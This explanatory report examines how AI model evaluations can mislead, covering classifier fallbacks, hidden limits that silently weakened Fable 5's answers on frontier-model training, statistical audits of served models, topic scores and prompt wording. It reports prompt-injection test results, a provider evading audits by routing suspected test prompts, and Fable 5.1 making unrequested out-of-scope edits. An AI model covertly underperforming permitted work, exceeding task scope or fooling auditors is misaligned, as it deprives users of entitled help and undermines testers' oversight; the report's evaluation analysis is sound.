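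A slightly worse alignment score doesn't necessarily make the fallback models more dangerous, because they are less capable and their help is less useful to someone planning harm. Anthropic says that at scores this low, the measures mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help, not how serious the help would be. The result matters more to a company worried about its own AI agents misbehaving, because a mid-task switch replaces the model it chose with one that behaves slightly worse.

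Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, show a starker division between Fable 5.1 and its fallback model. In one set of coding tests by Gray Swan, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a stronger attacker, 64% of requests went to the fallback model. All of the successful attacks were against that model, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. In tests of computer use, 21 of 29 successful attacks worked on a fallback model.

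From these figures, paddo argues that the gates send the riskiest traffic to the model least able to resist it. This fairly describes the test results, but it does not establish that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the same attacks. The classifiers diverted the requests that looked most suspicious, so those left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist. Sending the diverted attacks to Mythos 5.1 without gates would settle the question.

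Either way, an agent's resistance to attack depends partly on Opus 4.8, even if the buyer chose Fable 5.1 for its security scores. A buyer who cannot accept that risk can set the API to block flagged requests, but some tasks will then go unfinished.

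## Whether a tester can tell which model answered

Anthropic's API identifies the model that answers, so Vals AI could separate the tasks that Fable 5.1 solved alone from those that needed a fallback. Without such a record, a tester may not be able to tell whether a weak answer came from the model's lack of ability, a weaker model that took over, or a hidden restriction. Knowing the cause helps a buyer decide whether to choose another model or apply for a different access tier. Otherwise, the buyer may blame the model for a limit that the developer imposed.

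### The hidden limits in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it included limits that users could not see. They applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or the design of AI chips. Anthropic disclosed them in its 319-page system card. On this topic Fable 5 would still answer, with no fallback and no notice, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. The card gave three examples of how:

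- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights to change how the model behaves

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that build language models may be heavier users than most, which would lower that share but still leave it far above 0.03%.

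Anthropic wrote in the revised system card that it restricted the topic because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers most willing to break the terms would ignore a ban. A spokesperson also cited national security concerns, such as foreign adversaries using Claude to improve their chips, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

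Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the limits. Users can see which requests a visible safeguard catches and reword them until they get through. To withstand this, the safeguard has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard doesn't give users this feedback, so Anthropic could make it flag a narrower range and release the model sooner with few false positives.

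On June 10, after heavy criticism, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company warned that this would cause more false positives until it improved the classifiers.

On the day of the release, the software developer Jonathon Ready argued in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that if Claude gave him bad advice, he would not know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. He trains his own ranking model for a small travel app, and he could not tell whether such work counted as frontier development.

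According to thezvi, this doubt would spread far beyond the affected users. He argued that if half of all organisations worry that Anthropic is altering their answers, this does more harm than a visible fallback that is triggered ten times as often. He still defended Anthropic's right to restrict the topic, and pointed out that every AI company's training invisibly suppresses some answers.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab worried about the pace of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier work and let everyone else have it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

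Visible limits are better for measurement than hidden ones, even if they fire more often, which supports the critics of hidden limits. A tester can count visible flags and calculate a blended, strict or unflagged-only score, but cannot correct for flags that leave no trace. Correctly naming the answering model would not have exposed the hidden limits, because Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the limits as a silent switch to a less capable model, but according to the original card there was no switch.

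### What each surface records

Since the reversal, every Claude surface has given some sign when a classifier fires, but a tester can overlook it.

| Surface | Sign of a block or fallback | How a tester can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | A notice naming the model that answered | By saving only the text of the answer |
| Claude Code | An event in the session log | By reading only the answer |
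| API without fallback | A normal response with the stop reason "refusal" | By checking only for errors |
| API with fallback | The answering model's name, a marker at the switch and a list of attempts | By searching only for the marker |
| API batches | A stop reason of "refusal" on an item listed as "succeeded" | By counting successful items |

The marker is missing when a request goes straight to the fallback model after an earlier flag, because no model declined that request. Anthropic tells developers to check the list of attempts, which still shows that a fallback model ran.

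If a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway through a streamed answer and Opus 4.8 finishes it, the opening event of the stream will still name Fable 5. A program that records only that event will credit Fable 5 with the answer. An agent can also start helper agents that make their own model calls, and the fallback setting does not carry over to those calls. One task may therefore include both fallback answers and blocked requests.

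Classifier blocks and the model's own refusals produce the same stop reason. Anthropic directs developers to the category field to tell them apart, but that field can be empty when a refusal fits no named category.

Evaluation software can collect these signs automatically. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to its Inspect software, testers can make Inspect report a refusal as an error rather than count it as an ordinary failure. When a fallback model answers, Inspect records the requested model, the answering model and the number of switches in each task.

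On Amazon Bedrock, Inspect ignores the fallback option and prints a warning. A tester who misses the warning will think the run produced a blended score when it produced a strict one. Testers can still identify refusals, because AWS's published example response for Bedrock has the same stop reason and category.

### Whether public documents identify the system being served

All of these signs come from the provider. A tester who wants to check them needs some public link between the system that the developer evaluated and the one that answers requests. An audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, looked for this link in the public documents of seven model developers and six hosting companies. It required three things:

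- a versioned name for the exact model or system that the developer evaluated
- an identifier in the API that shows which version is answering
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims

None of the 13 providers met the full standard. In four small experiments, behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated tests. Some safety responses also redirected the user without refusing. The auditors could not establish what caused the differences because no provider ties its live system to a specific evaluated version.

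In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine give their models versioned names and seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated. Anthropic met this criterion only in part, because some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions. No company lets an outsider confirm that the model answering through the API is the one it evaluated.

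OpenAI's GPT-5 is a typical case. Its system card gives results for "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them.

A content hash, a code computed from a deployment's files, allows stronger identification. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with one. If the hash has not changed since a test, the files have not changed either. The customer still has to trust that Replicate runs the files it lists, and the hash does not cover filters outside those files.

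Terms of service can also discourage outsiders from checking. Abraham and Bucknall counted six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere bans it explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses against building competing products. One person scored all the companies and a co-author checked the evidence, so another reader might classify some clauses differently.

### Statistical tests of a model's identity

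Testers can also look for evidence in the answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on their own computers, and test whether both sets could have come from the same source.

Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two sets of samples. Let s be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

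distance = s(reference, reference) + s(API, API) − 2 × s(reference, API)

Suppose that two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also match at 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If they match at only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To find out whether chance could produce a distance of 12, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

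With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of flagging a system that really differs) of 77.4% against watermarked models and models with weights stored at lower precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, for under $1 per audit, and flagged 11. A flagged endpoint did not always perform worse. On a coding benchmark, the measured distance between an endpoint's answers and the reference model's explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

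Later work found the test less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models at reduced precision. Two genuine copies of one model could also look quite different because their hosts used different software.

A provider is harder to catch if it swaps only some of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each API answer among answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tried this test and an adapted version of the 2024 test with 200 API requests each. Neither ever detected a provider that swapped 10% of its answers when the tests had to tolerate normal differences between hosts.

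API-TAIL is designed for partial swaps:

1. Run each API answer through a local copy of the advertised model, and measure how surprising its tokens are to that model.
2. Subtract the surprise expected from the model's own answers, and divide by the standard deviation. This gives each answer a score, z.
3. Choose the temperature at which the z scores add up to about zero. This absorbs harmless differences in settings, which shift all the answers together.
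4. Count the answers with z above 3, and flag the provider if there are more than honest configurations would normally produce.

With 200 requests and 10% of answers swapped for a substitute model's, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. The highest false-alarm rate among 26 endpoints with no substitution was 6.9%. The test never detected the swap in one combination, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served by its developer with default settings. When another host served the same substitute, the test detected it 69% of the time, so detection depends on the serving route as well as the model.

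Fable 5's weights are not public, so a tester cannot run a local copy. *KBF* (2026) does not need one because it fingerprints a model using questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, with no false alarms in 16 trials. With so few trials, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

Testers can also check whether the model behind an endpoint has changed over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and track the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens. This can detect one step of further training, but many APIs do not reveal the probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead use prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With the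 temperature near zero, even a tiny change to the model can change which of the two it outputs.

The main features of these tests are as follows.

| Test | Cost | Reported result | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Under $1 | 77.4% median power | Trusted sample of answers |
| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | 100 local answers per API answer in the API-TAIL comparison | No power against 10% swaps in that comparison | Model weights |
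| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | About a thousandth of earlier methods | Detects one training step | Token probabilities and an earlier sample |
| *KBF* | At most $0.24 | 155 of 155 full swaps | Questions prepared on the real model |
| Chauvin and colleagues, near-tied tokens | About a thirtieth of comparable methods | Similar accuracy to tests using token probabilities | An earlier sample |
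| *API-TAIL* | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes of computing on one graphics chip | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 cases | Model weights |

### Why a restriction on one topic can escape detection

These tests can show that an endpoint differs from a reference, but not why. *The name is not the model*, an essay on LessWrong, describes sending 100 harmful requests to a Gemini model. Eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of them through the reseller OpenRouter and 12% through Google's own API. The author then compared two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same version. On 25 of the 99 prompts that could be compared, the same route complied each time and the other did not. The weights may have been identical, since a hidden instruction or a filter could also produce this pattern. A check of the weights alone would miss either cause.

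A restriction on a narrow topic is harder still to find, because most test prompts never touch it. Gao and colleagues mainly used passages from Wikipedia, and API-TAIL used ordinary conversations, code and mathematics. If a restriction affects a share r of requests, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The hidden limits in Fable 5 affected about 0.03% of ordinary requests (r ≈ 0.0003), so a sample of 200 would have had about a 6% chance of including any affected request. When 10% of answers are substituted, an API-TAIL audit includes about 20 of them. To expect 20 answers affected by the hidden limits, a tester would need to send roughly 67,000 ordinary requests.

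Sending only prompts about training language models would solve the sampling problem, but the tester would still need unrestricted answers for comparison. The limits were in place from the first day, so no earlier sample existed. After the reversal, flagged requests went to a different model, Opus 4.8, so a tester who repeated the test would have compared weakened Fable 5 answers with Opus 4.8 answers.

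An outsider could still look for indirect evidence by comparing Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on ordinary machine-learning tasks with its lead on tasks about training large models. A much smaller lead on the second set would be suspicious, though Fable 5 might just be weaker on those tasks. The comparison also needs many tasks, because with 50 in each set and success rates near 50%, each lead has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

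A provider that wanted to deceive testers could make detection harder by recognising likely test prompts and sending them to the advertised model. The 2025 rank-based study did not test its method against such a provider. Anthropic disclosed the existence of the June limits in the system card, which is where its critics learned of them.

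## How well an overall score predicts performance on one topic

Even when no safeguard triggers and the tester knows which model answered, an overall score can mislead a user who cares about one topic. Correlations between benchmarks are good evidence that the score ranks models correctly on average. But it predicts a model's success at one kind of work, such as proving theorems, only if the model is about as good at that work as its general level implies and the user knows how hard the work is.

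### Why a score near 50% rarely means a coin toss

Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, has 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own research, such as fitting a model or reconstructing an image. An agent works on each task from a command line, and hidden tests check the files it produces. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each task, and it succeeded 52.6% of the time on average. But any given model solved about two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. A scientist who repeatedly gives a model the same kind of job will probably find that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

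This split also makes the score less certain. If every task had the same 52.6% chance of success, 700 trials would give a standard error of √(0.526 × 0.474 ÷ 700), or 1.9 points. If the model always passed or always failed each task, only the number of tasks would matter, and the error would be 6 points. Anthropic reported errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for every model, about double the error on Terminal-Bench 4.0. More runs of the same tasks would barely reduce the error.

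A single capability score can still describe a model that succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. Under the logistic formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1, a model has an 80% chance of success on a task 1.4 units easier than its capability and a 20% chance on one 1.4 units harder. If tasks vary widely in difficulty, most results will be near-certain successes or failures even if no model has special strengths. Results count against a single score only when a weaker model beats a stronger one at a particular kind of work.

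The model with the highest average score can still be matched or beaten on individual tasks. FrontierSWE v2 consists of 34 engineering and research projects on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 had the highest average, 0.57 out of 1, and led on 22 of the 33 tasks for which every model had a score. On the other 11, at least one other model did as well or better. The gaps were generally small, though, and each model had only five attempts per task.

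### Topics on which the ranking changes

Anthropic's September results show how unevenly one model can improve on another:

| Benchmark | Fable 5/Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1/Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 24.7% | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 54.1% | 54.7% | 59.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.3% | 62.1% | 59.8% |

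The newer model more than doubled its predecessor's score on scientific workflows and gained about one point on SWE-bench Pro. Both results are consistent with a single capability number, because the same improvement raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. A single number can't explain why Opus 5 leads on SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots and design mock-ups to software repairs, when it is the weaker model on the other three benchmarks. Someone who fixes user interfaces might do better with Opus 5.

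The public results for Terminal-Bench-Science also include a topic where the overall leader did not come first. Across three trials per task, Opus 5 had the highest overall score at 30.0%, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4% and Fable 5 at 21.4%. Opus 5 beat the other two in the life, physical, Earth and engineering sciences, but Fable 5 led in mathematics with 33.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 31.4%.

These percentages fit 17 and 16 successes in 51 trials, which would mean 17 mathematics tasks. Opus 5 could then have had up to 15 successes, so the reversal may reflect a difference of two trials. Fable 5's gates might also have lowered its scores in the other sciences but not in mathematics. The reviewers tuned task difficulty against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in particular, which may have made those two look slightly weaker relative to other models.

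The ranking has since changed completely. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page now lists GPT-6 Astra first at 68.1% and Opus 5.5 second at 63.3%. It lists Fable 5.1 at 40%, far below Anthropic's figure of 52.6%. That difference is too large for chance variation between runs of the same tasks, so the setups probably differed.

AA-Omniscience offers far more questions per topic. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains. Models answer without tools, and the instructions tell them to abstain if they are unsure. The main score is

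index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

A model that abstains on every question scores 0, and one that is wrong more often than right scores below 0. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall index of the 36 models tested, at 4.8. It also led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

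These changes at the top are weaker evidence than they seem. Only three models scored above zero overall, and they were within five points of one another. If the domains are equal in size, each has 1,000 questions, and a domain score for Claude 4.1 Opus has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Chance may therefore have decided which model led in some domains. The standard error is about 7 points on a single topic, with about 143 questions, and about 22 points on a topic in the public sample, which has 600 questions in total and about 14 per topic. Jackson and colleagues warn that results from the public sample are unreliable even for whole domains.

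The full set gives much better evidence about overall factual reliability, because with 6,000 questions the error is about one point. Llama 3.1 405B did better on this index than Kimi K2 Thinking, even though it ranked behind the leading models of the time on many other evaluations. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had strong general scores but did badly here because they often answered wrongly when they should have abstained. A general index would have misled a buyer who needed a model that abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

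The choice of metric can also change which model ranks first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, 44 against 43, a gap within the margin of error. Accuracy matters more for a user who checks every answer, while the index is the better guide for one who acts on answers without checking them.

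### How small samples create specialities by chance

Supporters of a single score can argue that many apparent specialities are accidents of small samples. Suppose that Opus 5 really is 7.6 points better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every science, which is its overall lead on Terminal-Bench-Science. If each of the five sciences had 14 tasks, the gap between the two models in one science would have a standard error of roughly 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol would then come out ahead in any given science about 22% of the time. The chance of its leading in at least one of the five would be

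1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71

Anyone who searches a table of topics for exceptions will therefore usually find an apparent one, even when there are no real ones. The mathematics result is about what chance would produce.

Ignoring topic results altogether would be wrong too, because some specialities are real. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It treats a model's topic scores as variations around its overall score and pulls each one towards that overall score. The less data there is on a topic, the stronger the pull:

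estimate = overall score + w × (topic score − overall score)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the topic score, and τ, as before, is the typical real gap between a topic and the overall level. Fable 5's mathematics score of 33.3% can serve as an example, with its overall score of 21.4%. The standard error for all 70 tasks is about 4 points, so for 17 tasks it is about 4 × √(70 ÷ 17), or 8 points. With τ at 7 points, the figure used earlier for whole benchmarks, w is 49 ÷ (49 + 64), or 0.43. The estimate is

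21.4 + 0.43 × 11.9 ≈ 26.5%

More than half of the apparent advantage in mathematics disappears. With ten times as many tasks and the same scores, the estimate would be about 32%, because the data would outweigh the pull.

A statistician estimates τ from the results of many models on many topics by checking how much more the scores vary than sampling error would explain. If they vary no more than that, τ is zero and the overall score is the best estimate for every topic. A fuller model would also allow for some topics being easier for all models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9 points higher in mathematics than overall, so much of Fable 5's 11.9-point advantage there probably reflects easier tasks.

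Pulling topic scores toward the overall score makes them more accurate on average but can hide a real weakness. If a model's training left out a rare programming language, a ten-question test of that language might correctly score the model at zero, but the hierarchical estimate would still be well above zero. A tester with an independent reason to expect a weakness should give the overall score less weight.

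### Predicting success from what a task demands

A user can also predict success from the task itself. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced a method called ADeLe, which rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. The method works as follows:

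1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question on every scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, using a written description and three examples for each level.
2. The tested model answers 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. For each scale, the evaluators select questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level.
4. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences.
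5. To predict success on a new question, the evaluators train a separate program, called an assessor, on that model's past results. Its inputs are the question's 18 ratings and how hard the answer is to guess.

A model's profile across the 18 abilities can explain why it fails a task. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale, and a gain on any other scale would not help. One overall score would hide the differences between the profiles of the 15 models tested. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, numbers and picking out relevant information.

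Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions with AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The table shows averages across the models.

| Questions predicted | From the demand ratings | By a fine-tuned language model | From the average score |
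|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings lost less accuracy on unfamiliar material than those of the language model, which predicted success directly from the text of the question. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the assessor on those ratings took four seconds per tested model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model.

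The method's accuracy fell more for the stronger reasoning models. It dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues partly blame a shortage of very hard questions. Newer models are much stronger than o1, so the method would need harder questions to work as well on them.

The comparison with the average score is less impressive than it looks, because an average gives every question the same chance of success and so scores 0.50 by definition. The results show that some questions are predictably harder than others, which a supporter of a single score would accept. A fairer test would compare the 18-scale ratings with a single difficulty rating for each question. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as all 18, so the full set may be more detailed than prediction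 requires.

Later work on coding agents predicts success on individual tasks from one ability number and the difficulty of each task. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold. It puts their sum into the same logistic formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1 and a separate difficulty for each task. If the two abilities are 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance of success is 73% on a task of difficulty 1 and 27% on a task of difficulty 3. For a task that no agent has tried, the researchers estimate difficulty from its description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution, using a formula fitted to tasks with known results.

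On all four coding benchmarks tested, these estimates sorted successes from failures significantly better than each agent's average success rate did. The method gives each agent only one ability number, so it cannot represent a model that is good at web interfaces and bad at databases. The results suggest that a user can predict performance better from an overall score by also estimating how hard the task is. However, a user with a new request has no reference solution or tests, and would have to estimate difficulty from less information.

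A profile also needs test questions that demand a lot of each ability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a set of 19,535 questions, each rated by how much it requires of eight abilities. Every question requires language, but 97% require it only at the two lowest levels. A model that can only write simple sentences might do as well on those questions as one that can draft a treaty. No question reaches level 5 on any ability, so the set can't show which model would do best at the most demanding work.

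### Whether a test measures the ability it is named for

Profiles and topic scores are useful only if the tests behind them measure what users think they measure. Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability of interest, such as reasoning, rather than about some other skill, such as following a required format.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles presenting them, 78.2% defined the ability being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Pairs of reviewers who assessed the same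 article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

One example in the review is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle the awkward numbers in an engineer's calculation.

ADeLe's ratings can be used to check for such problems. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to logic. Several tests of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to separate good models from very good ones.

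In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant general factor behind the scores looked like a proxy for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a method that ignores measurement error. If an overall score mostly reflects size, it will be less useful for choosing between models of similar size, which may still differ in their abilities.

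A benchmark can also measure something useful that its name does not suggest. FrontierCode, by the AI company Cognition, has 150 coding tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. Hidden tests check whether the code works, but any edit to a file outside the scope of the task counts as a failure, even if the edit is correct. On the larger version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort, with 63.6%, and its score fell at every higher setting. Its pass rate on correctness kept rising with effort, but at high effort it sometimes made small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file or editing a documentation page. Fable 5 made fewer such changes, and its score kept rising with effort.

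Anthropic reported a related problem with DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. Its hidden tests often fit only one reference solution. Fable 5.1 sometimes failed because it added input checks or followed the project's conventions more closely, although Anthropic considered its code at least as good.

Anthropic has an interest in explaining away low scores, but FrontierCode's rule has a clear purpose, which is to reward changes that a project can accept without further editing. A maintainer who handles hundreds of contributions may well prefer the model that leaves other files alone. A developer who reviews every change could look at the correctness results instead, which would give them reason to choose a higher effort setting. Either could also ask the model to make fewer unrequested changes. When Anthropic added an instruction to be brief and avoid unnecessary comments, Fable 5.1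 made fewer edits outside the task.

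## How much results depend on the wording of a request

One added instruction changed how Fable 5.1 edited code. Wording can also affect results when the task stays the same. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two wordings of the same request, but a benchmark normally tests only one, on the assumption that the model would do equally well on the other.

### Early findings and the role of scoring

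In 2023 and 2024 researchers found that trivial changes to a prompt could have large effects. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, describe a case in which relabelling the answer options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. *POSIX* (2024) proposed an index of this sensitivity and noted that the documents announcing new models often did not mention it.

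Hua and colleagues argued that rigid scoring caused much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording. On multiple-choice tests, many evaluators count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without reading its reply. Scored this way, Google's Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge across 12 prompt templates. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so the worst templates had probably broken the scoring. When a second language model judged the replies instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

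Better scoring did not remove the effect on every benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the same correlation only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also checked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Across all six, 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself, which real users reword.

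Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions in four benchmarks and tested 13 models on them. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but for some models the outcome changed on up to 23% of questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they compared GPT-3.5's most common result across wordings with its original result. The two differed on 21.8% of questions, but the score fell by only 2.3 points because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Some of the differences were switches from a wrong answer to no answer, which the study counts as changes but which do not affect the score.

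### Measuring success across wordings

To report this hidden variation, the same team defined the accessibility of a request, A, as the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*). If a model answers seven of ten wordings correctly, A is 0.7.

Accessibility is also the chance of success on a randomly chosen wording. For k wordings chosen independently, two formulas follow:

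at least one success in k wordings = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

success in all k wordings = average of Aᵏ

Both averages run over all the requests in the benchmark. The researchers call the first Access@k and the second Reliable@k. Access@k suits a programmer who can test each answer and rephrase the request if it fails. Reliable@k suits a company whose customers phrase the same request differently and whose software acts on the answers without checking them.

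Two hypothetical models can have the same average accessibility but differ on individual requests. Model X has an accessibility of 0.5 on every request, while Model Y has 1 on half of the requests and 0 on the other half.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one random wording | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least one success in five wordings | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Success in all five wordings | 0.03 | 0.50 |

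A conventional benchmark would probably score both models near 50%. The programmer should choose X, which will almost always succeed within five attempts. The company should choose Y, because X will fail at least one of five customers on nearly every request. Y's failures are also easier to plan for, since the company can find out which requests Y can't handle and send them elsewhere.

With two wordings the trade-off is exact, because

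[1 − (1 − A)²] + A² = 2A

If two models have the same mean accessibility, one model's lead on Access@2 therefore equals its deficit on Reliable@2. The researchers also draw a curve for each model showing what share of requests reaches each level of accessibility. They prove that if two models have equal means and their curves cross exactly once, the model with more requests at high accessibility does at least as well on Reliable@k, and no better on Access@k, for every k.

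A tester has only a limited number of wordings, so raising the observed share of correct answers to the power k gives a biased estimate of the chance that a model gets k different wordings right. Suppose a model gets four of seven wordings right. Squaring 4/7 gives 0.33, but this allows the same wording to be drawn twice. The model gets both wordings right in only 6 of the 21 possible pairs of different wordings, or 0.29. The study uses this kind of count.

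### How the study tested equivalent wordings

The researchers used six benchmarks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual answers, GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. They ran between 18 and 21 models on each benchmark and prepared the wordings as follows:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question, either by changing its structure or by giving it a tone such as formal, casual or polite.
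2. A filter removed rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original.
3. Two other language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, checked that each remaining rewrite asked for the same thing.
4. A smaller model checked that the original and the rewrite each implied the other.

The study kept only requests with at least five valid formulations, which left 106 to 902 requests per benchmark, typically with seven to ten formulations each. In most tests, the models always output their most probable next word, which removes most of the chance variation between runs.

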